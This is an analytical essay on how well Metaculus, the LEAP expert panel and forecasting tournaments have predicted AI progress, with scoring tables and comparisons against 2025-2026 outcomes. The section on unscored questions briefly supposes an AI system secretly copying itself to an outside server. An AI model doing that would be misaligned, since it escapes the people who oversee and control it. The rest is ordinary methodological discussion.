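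Hoga and Lehmann blame impatience. A forecaster on an unscheduled event gets a score soon if it happens and has to wait for the deadline if it doesn't. Someone who cares more about scores that arrive soon should therefore overstate the chance of a Yes. In their model, if the true chance is x and the forecaster cares w times as much about the score for a Yes, the best forecast is

wx / (wx + 1 − x).

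Raising 17.1% to 25% requires a w of about 1.6. That is a steep discount for questions that often last only months, so forecasters probably also overestimate how often things change. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann balanced the two groups of questions by topic and compared each forecaster's forecasts across the groups. But those checks would not remove a gap caused by a general tendency to expect too much change.

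Only 2% to 3% of the predictions in their data were about AI, but the same error may affect AI questions, since many ask whether a milestone will arrive before a deadline. The error doesn't show in an uncorrected record, because early Yes resolutions make forecasts that are too high look accurate or even too low.

### Questions that never get a score

Some questions are never scored. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question was flawed. Until April 2023 it used "Ambiguous" for both. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%.

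Track records leave out questions that are annulled or resolved as Ambiguous, including two about AI. Lawrence (2023), in *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance*, asked about scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The question attracted 64 forecasters, and Metaculus annulled it in September 2025. Barnett (2021), in *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?*, attracted 37 forecasters. Metaculus resolved that question as Ambiguous on 1 January 2023, ten weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4. The crowd's median date, August 2022, was almost seven months too early.

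Dropping 8% of questions could change a score noticeably. If the crowd averaged 0.15 on 92 questions and a much worse 0.50 on the other eight, its average over all 100 would be 0.18. But many dropped questions have no clear answer, so nobody can calculate their scores.

Annulment also affects which subjects the record covers. For example, a news report could establish that an AI system had secretly copied itself to an outside server before 2028, but nothing could establish that this never happened. If Metaculus scored such questions only when the event came to light, forecasters would have nothing to lose by saying 99%. Metaculus therefore annuls them even if the event happens. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it probably leaves the record with more questions about published test scores and fewer about hidden failures.

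Other questions have an answer that nobody has entered. Someone who had written many questions on the specialist AI site told the 2021 researcher that up to 40 overdue ones would be resolved within weeks. Eighteen months later, this had not happened. Metaculus says it will resolve all questions, but any analysis done before a question is resolved will lack its answer.

The overdue questions probably have a higher share of No answers. Bosse and colleagues found that questions about obscure events that had not happened were among the hardest to resolve, because a lack of news reports doesn't prove that nothing happened. Checking an answer carefully took a person 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI. If the easy Yes answers are recorded first, the record again has too many Yes answers.

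### Near chance or not

The 2023 dispute over whether Metaculus's AI forecasts were near chance also arose from differences in the choice of questions. The score of 0.237 came from the roughly 46 resolved binary questions in the "Artificial Intelligence" category on the site's track record page. Metaculus staff counted a question as AI-related if it belonged to any of four categories, which gave 64 questions and a score of 0.207.

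If the larger set contains all of the smaller one, the 18 added questions must have averaged about 0.13. How skilled the crowd appears therefore depends on those 18 questions and how people had labeled them. The larger set is fairer because it doesn't depend on which of several similar labels an author picked. But it covers many kinds of question, including company funding, new laws and the popularity of research fields. The Metaculus team acknowledged that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any one.

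The two sides also needed to agree on what "chance" means.

| Forecast on every question | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A random probability | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 36%, the usual share of Yes answers on Metaculus | 0.23 |
| Community Prediction, one category | 0.237 |
| Community Prediction, all 64 questions | 0.207 |

The crowd did slightly worse on the narrow category than someone who knew only how often Metaculus questions resolve Yes, but it did better on the wider set.

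Metaculus staff also ran a simulation. They assumed that each of the 64 questions had a true probability equal to its average Community Prediction, drew random outcomes many times and scored the crowd each time. The simulated crowd was perfectly calibrated by construction, yet it scored worse than the real crowd's 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The real score therefore gives no reason to think the crowd was badly calibrated.

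This doesn't settle the original complaint, because a calibrated crowd may still know very little. To show skill, the crowd has to beat the constant 36% forecast in the table by more than luck could explain. A perfectly calibrated crowd that gives 71% to the likelier answer on every question has an expected score of 0.206, with a margin of error of about 0.05 in either direction over 64 unrelated questions. An actual score of 0.207 could then easily come from a crowd no better than the constant forecast.

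### Questions that share an answer

The simulation treated the 64 questions as independent, but AI questions often depend on the same events. A powerful new model can settle several questions about test scores at once, and a chip shortage can delay many milestones. Question groups make this worse because Metaculus scores each part separately. In a group on whether a milestone will arrive by 2025, by 2026 and by 2027, one late breakthrough can produce three bad scores.

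The earlier formula for correlated forecasters works for correlated questions too, and it gives the number of independent questions that the 64 are worth.

| Correlation between scores | 64 questions are worth | Margin of error on a score of 0.207 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | ±0.05 |
| 0.05 | 15 | ±0.10 |
| 0.1 | 9 | ±0.13 |

Nobody has published the correlation among Metaculus's AI questions. But even at 0.05, which seems modest for questions about one fast-moving technology, the 64 questions can't distinguish a crowd with insight from one with none.

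The shortage of Yes answers in 2021 is also less striking if the outcomes were correlated. With a correlation of 0.05, a crowd whose forecasts were right would see 11 or fewer developments about 12% of the time, rather than 2.5%. The researcher made the same point without quantifying it.

In tournaments, Metaculus gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others. An analyst could do the same for the AI record, or count each group of related questions as one. Either choice would leave a much smaller sample.

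### The moment of scoring

A forecast's score also depends on the moment at which it is scored. In the tabulation used earlier to compare the two Metaculus aggregates, the Community Prediction scored 0.121 at resolution, 0.123 when questions closed and 0.153 averaged over all times. In 2023 the track record page showed scores at resolution by default, which gave the best of the three scores.

Scores at close and at resolution are almost equal because nobody can update a forecast after a question closes, so the two forecasts are the same unless the question resolves early. Metaculus used to advise question writers to close a question half to two-thirds of the way to its resolution date, but now recommends closing most questions just before the answer is due. The closing forecast on a newer question may therefore come only a day before the answer, while on an older question it could come well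 before.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) shows how much the moment of scoring can matter. The question compared new models with GPT-4 at its release, stayed open for two years, and resolved No in mid-2025 with the Community Prediction at 10%.

| Scoring method | Forecast that counts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| At close | 10% | 0.01 |
| Over the whole two years | Equivalent to a constant 72% | 0.52 |

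The second row comes from the crowd's average Baseline score of −85.7, which is what a forecaster would get for saying 72% throughout. The crowd was confidently wrong for most of the two years, but a record scored at close would list this question as a success. The crowd's Peer score was +14.9, so the typical participant did even worse.

The 2021 study scored forecasts a quarter of the way through each question's life, which excludes near-certain forecasts made just before a question ends. But a quarter of the way through a 77-day question, only 58 days remain, so this method scores long-range forecasts only when the questions are long.

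A better way to test long-range accuracy is to group forecasts by how long before the question resolved they were made. One 2023 comparison did this for the Community Prediction.

| Time before resolution | All subjects: questions | Brier score | AI category: questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.198 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.205 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.240 |
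| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.254 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.292 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0 | – |

A year before AI questions resolved, the crowd did no better than a constant forecast of 50%, although the Metaculus Prediction scored better. Each row covers a different set of questions, because a question that lasts four months can't have a forecast from six months before it resolves. Longer questions also resolve Yes less often, which should make good scores easier to get. The crowd's scores on AI questions were still worse for earlier forecasts, but 13 questions are too few to show whether this was more than chance.

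Scoring forecasts from a set time before resolution has another flaw, because forecasters don't know when an event will happen. If a ten-year question resolves Yes after three years, the forecast from one year before resolution was made eight years before the deadline.

The best test of whether to trust a forecast years ahead is how accurate forecasts were that many years before the deadline, counting only questions whose deadlines have passed. The next best is a score averaged over the whole time each question was open, provided the questions were open for years. Scores at close and at resolution mostly measure how quickly a crowd notices news.

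Almost no published score for AI questions meets this standard. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker, analyzed 111 questions on AI progress with horizons from six months to more than six years, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. But it mainly scored the Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed.

No analysis from 2025 or 2026 appears to score Metaculus's AI questions separately, so the published AI record covers only questions that had resolved by mid-2023. It does not measure how well the crowd forecast the rapid progress since then. Many questions from 2023 with deadlines two or three years away have now resolved, so Metaculus could run the first sizable test of its AI forecasts made that far ahead.

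## Errors about AI progress that the whole crowd shares

Forecasters on AI questions read many of the same papers, look at the same charts and often start from the same reference figure, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. No aggregation rule can remove such an error, though more resolved questions would reveal it.

If every forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, any median or average is also 20%, however the forecasts are weighted. If the event then happens, extremizing makes the score worse because it moves the forecast closer to 0%.

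| Rule | Forecast | Brier score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any median or average | 20% | 0.64 |
| Extremized from a base rate of 36%, factor 1.73 | 12% | 0.77 |
| Extremized from 50%, factor 1.73 | 8% | 0.84 |

One miss like this is weak evidence of a shared error, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Stronger evidence would be that events the crowd puts at 20% happen 43% of the time. Multiplying the odds of every forecast by 3 would correct that error, since it turns 20% into 43%. Extremizing can't correct it, because it pushes forecasts that are already below 50% even lower.

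To apply that remedy, someone has to know the direction of the error in advance, and on AI the direction has changed. In the July 2021 sample of Metaculus's AI questions, the forecasts implied that about 17 developments would happen, and 11 did. An analyst who responded by halving the odds on later forecasts would have lowered a 20% forecast to 11%, but most of the evidence since then suggests that forecasts of AI's abilities were already too low.

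### The 2019 tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress, with cash prizes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), Prieto analyzed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023.

One analysis looked for a shared error by measuring how much of the crowd's probability lay below the true value on each question. The share is 50% if the truth fell exactly on the crowd's median and 95% if it was far higher than the crowd expected. If the crowd is unbiased, the shares should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A statistical test did not detect a departure from an even spread across all 69 questions.

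Forecasters' errors differed across the four kinds of question. They underestimated AI systems' scores on benchmarks. They overestimated computing power, such as the total capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and the number of new preprints in various research fields. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the stock market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference. Errors in opposite directions canceled out in the pooled result, so its even spread did not show that the crowd understood each subject.

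The overestimates may have little to do with AI progress. Prieto points out that the fastest supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of preprints over six months may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. The benchmark result is more relevant, though most of these questions came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The crowd's average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numeric and date questions on Metaculus. Spreading the probability evenly over a question's range scores 0, and about 70% of the tournament forecasts did better than that. When a forecast was too high, the true value was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd were well calibrated, the true value would be four times as likely to fall between the 10th and the 50th percentiles as below the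 10th.

Accuracy did not vary with the time between a question closing and resolving, or with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100. A shared error would explain why extra forecasters didn't help, but so would diminishing returns, since a crowd gains little accuracy after the first 30 people.

### The existential-risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

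| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress. Every figure in the table is below 50%, so no way of combining the forecasts would have produced a good one.

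The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. A general reluctance to believe in new technology therefore doesn't explain their mistake about AI.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals, but no more accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

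### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey planned to run for three years. The second round, reported in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy think tanks.

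The institute goes back to the same panel, which makes it possible to follow each person's updates, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. Turnover among forecasters therefore hides changes of opinion less than it does on Metaculus.

The panel's experts disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. But a crowd can disagree widely and still share an error. For example, forecasts of a benchmark score can range from 5% to 50% when the actual score turns out to be 90%.

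Many of LEAP's forecasts are for 2030 or 2040 and can't be checked yet, but a few short-range ones have outcomes. In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task that AI can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

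| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI first manages 8-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), that was already within the range of the expert and superforecaster medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Roughly the progress that all three groups had expected over eight months came in under three weeks.

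Some LEAP questions can't reveal an error the whole panel shares, because the panelists' own opinions determine the outcome. One asks for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, with a median date of 2050. If the panel is slow to recognize AGI, the question will resolve late and the forecast will look right. Questions of this type are also easy to misread. After a reader complained about a similar question on the speed of AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected how its report and *Introducing LEAP* described the result.

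### Forecasts against outcomes in 2025 and 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over about 18 months. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel on the first two measures below. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems.

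| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

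In his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario known for its fast pace, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd took part in the contest he is scoring, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so this conclusion suits him. He also lists his own misses. He predicted 6 hours on METR's measure by the end of 2026, which still seemed on track in October and is well above the panel's medians.

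### The Millennium Problems

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. Only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, had been solved before 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

In August and September 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over the 15 years. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human forecasters and AI forecasting systems gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the problems that year.

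Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

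A 5% forecast on an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of −3.0. Extremizing by 1.73 would have cut the forecast to 0.6% and worsened the log score to −5.1. The event was ten times as likely to happen if the right forecast was 50% as if it was 5%.

That overstates the evidence a little, because commentators picked this forecast after it had failed. If no proof had appeared, few people would have cited the 5% as a success. But the LEAP forecast and the survey of researchers were already on record, and both also put the likely date much too late.

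A quarter of the LEAP experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. In hindsight the first group looks better, but nobody knew at the time which group would be more accurate. The median would have been the same if the first group had all forecast just above it.

### How a crowd arrives at the same wrong number

Todd attributes his own low forecasts partly to an uncertainty that would affect many people at once. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

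In an invented example, the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months on an older trend and every four months on a more recent one. Over a year and a half, it would grow about 6-fold on the older trend and about 23-fold on the faster one. The geometric mean, about 12-fold, is a sensible compromise, but everyone who predicts it will be too low by a factor of about two if the faster trend continues, and too high by the same factor if the older trend returns.

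His second reason is that he treated benchmark gains as additive instead of multiplicative. Going from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the next equal step leads to 8%. Four such steps from 2% bring the score to 32%, while someone who adds two points each time expects 10%.

A survey can also mislead everyone who answers it by giving them outdated figures. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the year's AI progress. It told them that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualized revenue of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part came from August 2024. The correct combined figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

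The outdated starting figure for revenue explains only part of why the forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that many people multiplied by two or three, and even three times the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Still, if 421 people start from the same outdated number, they will make the same mistake, and a larger survey would have repeated it.

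### How strong the pattern is

The AI Digest survey is also the best evidence against a universal tendency to underestimate AI.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
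| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

AI Digest's forecasters were almost exactly right about the 2025 FrontierMath score. Months later, Todd and most of the LEAP panel expected a lower score for the end of 2026. AI Digest's forecasters mostly came from its newsletter and from posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were probably less surprised by fast progress because they already believed in it. That doesn't make them better forecasters in general, since their forecasts would have been too high if progress had slowed, as their forecast of public concern about technology was.

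Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. This was easier to predict, though, because national economies rarely change much in two years, so a forecaster could be right by assuming no change. It does rule out the idea that people underestimate everything about AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and lately at about the expected rate.

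Another reply is that the four misses count as little more than one error. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon and AI companies' revenue all rose faster because the same models improved faster, so a forecaster who misjudged that one trend would miss on all four.

In the existential-risk tournament, the implied chance of all four AI outcomes happening depends heavily on whether they had a common cause. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put that chance at about 1 in 32,000. If a single cause drove all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. Under the same two assumptions, the experts' probabilities give 1 in 500 and up to 8.6%.

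The Olympiad result is also subject to the bias towards early answers, because by mid-2025 that question could have been resolved only if AI had already won gold. Without that result, the upper limit rises to 7.2% for superforecasters and 21.4% for experts. An outcome with a one-in-five chance is not surprising, so on a strict reading these benchmarks provide little evidence against the experts and somewhat more against the superforecasters.

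The Forecasting Research Institute's second source of data, LEAP, makes chance a less likely explanation for the errors, because its forecasters saw the faster trend in 2025 and still underestimated the next year's results. Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI every year, though he adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. The earlier Metaculus samples are exceptions to "every year", since the 2021 forecasts leaned toward overestimating progress and the 2019 tournament was mixed. The safest conclusion is that since about 2022 most forecasters have underestimated AI's results on tests of ability, and often its revenue, while their record on other subjects is mixed.

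### Experts, superforecasters and open platforms

These results come from different groups, and a finding about one may not hold for another. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were much more skeptical of AI than the experts were. In LEAP's first three rounds, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of forecasts about AI progress, and where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected AI to handle 8-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did, and they expected AGI in 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

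The superforecasters had also changed their minds more. In both the first and eighth rounds, the institute asked people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. A group that starts out furthest from the truth may end up no worse than the others if it moves the most.

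None of this directly measures Metaculus, whose AI questions have no published score after mid-2023. Its forecasters might have shared the error, since many of them read the same news as the LEAP panel. But a panelist's answer from August 2025 stands until the institute asks again, while a Metaculus forecaster can update the day a new model comes out. On a FrontierMath question open from August 2025 to the end of 2026, an active crowd would have raised its forecast within months. Its time-averaged score would then look much better than the panel's, although its first forecast might have been just as low. Only a score from soon after the question opened would show whether Metaculus users had anticipated the progress better than the panel.

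AI forecasting systems now rival the best human forecasters on other subjects, but Alexander counts them among those who underestimated AI progress. The systems learn from what people have written, so they may have picked up the same expectations.

### Does a record in geopolitics carry over to AI?

Most superforecasters earned the title on questions about elections, wars and treaties. On such questions, forecasters often do better by expecting less change than the headlines suggest. In the existential-risk tournament, an algorithm that always predicted no change beat individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. On AI benchmarks, the habit of expecting little change leads to forecasts that are too low, because scores have kept rising quickly.

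A forecasting platform could be well calibrated overall and still err in the same direction on every AI question. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an October 2026 study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 subject areas, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential ones.

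Skill at forecasting AI's technical progress doesn't seem to transfer easily to forecasting its social and political effects either. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, and neither happened as he described. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are also roughly on track, but *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and those laboratories still compete.

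Nardo argues that people forecast AI's abilities well by extending straight lines on a logarithmic chart, and that no such line exists for how the public or a government will react. The evidence is only two scenarios, which Nardo chose and which share some authors. But the argument matters for choosing forecasters. Whether the United States will require cybersecurity around AI models depends mostly on Congress, so a record in politics may be more useful for that question than a record on benchmarks. A benchmark record is probably more useful for predicting when AI will reach a given score.

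Even a good short-range record on the right subject may not help with questions decades ahead. In the existential-risk tournament, the participants who scored best by mid-2025 held about the same views on long-term risks as those who scored worst. One question in the next batch, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
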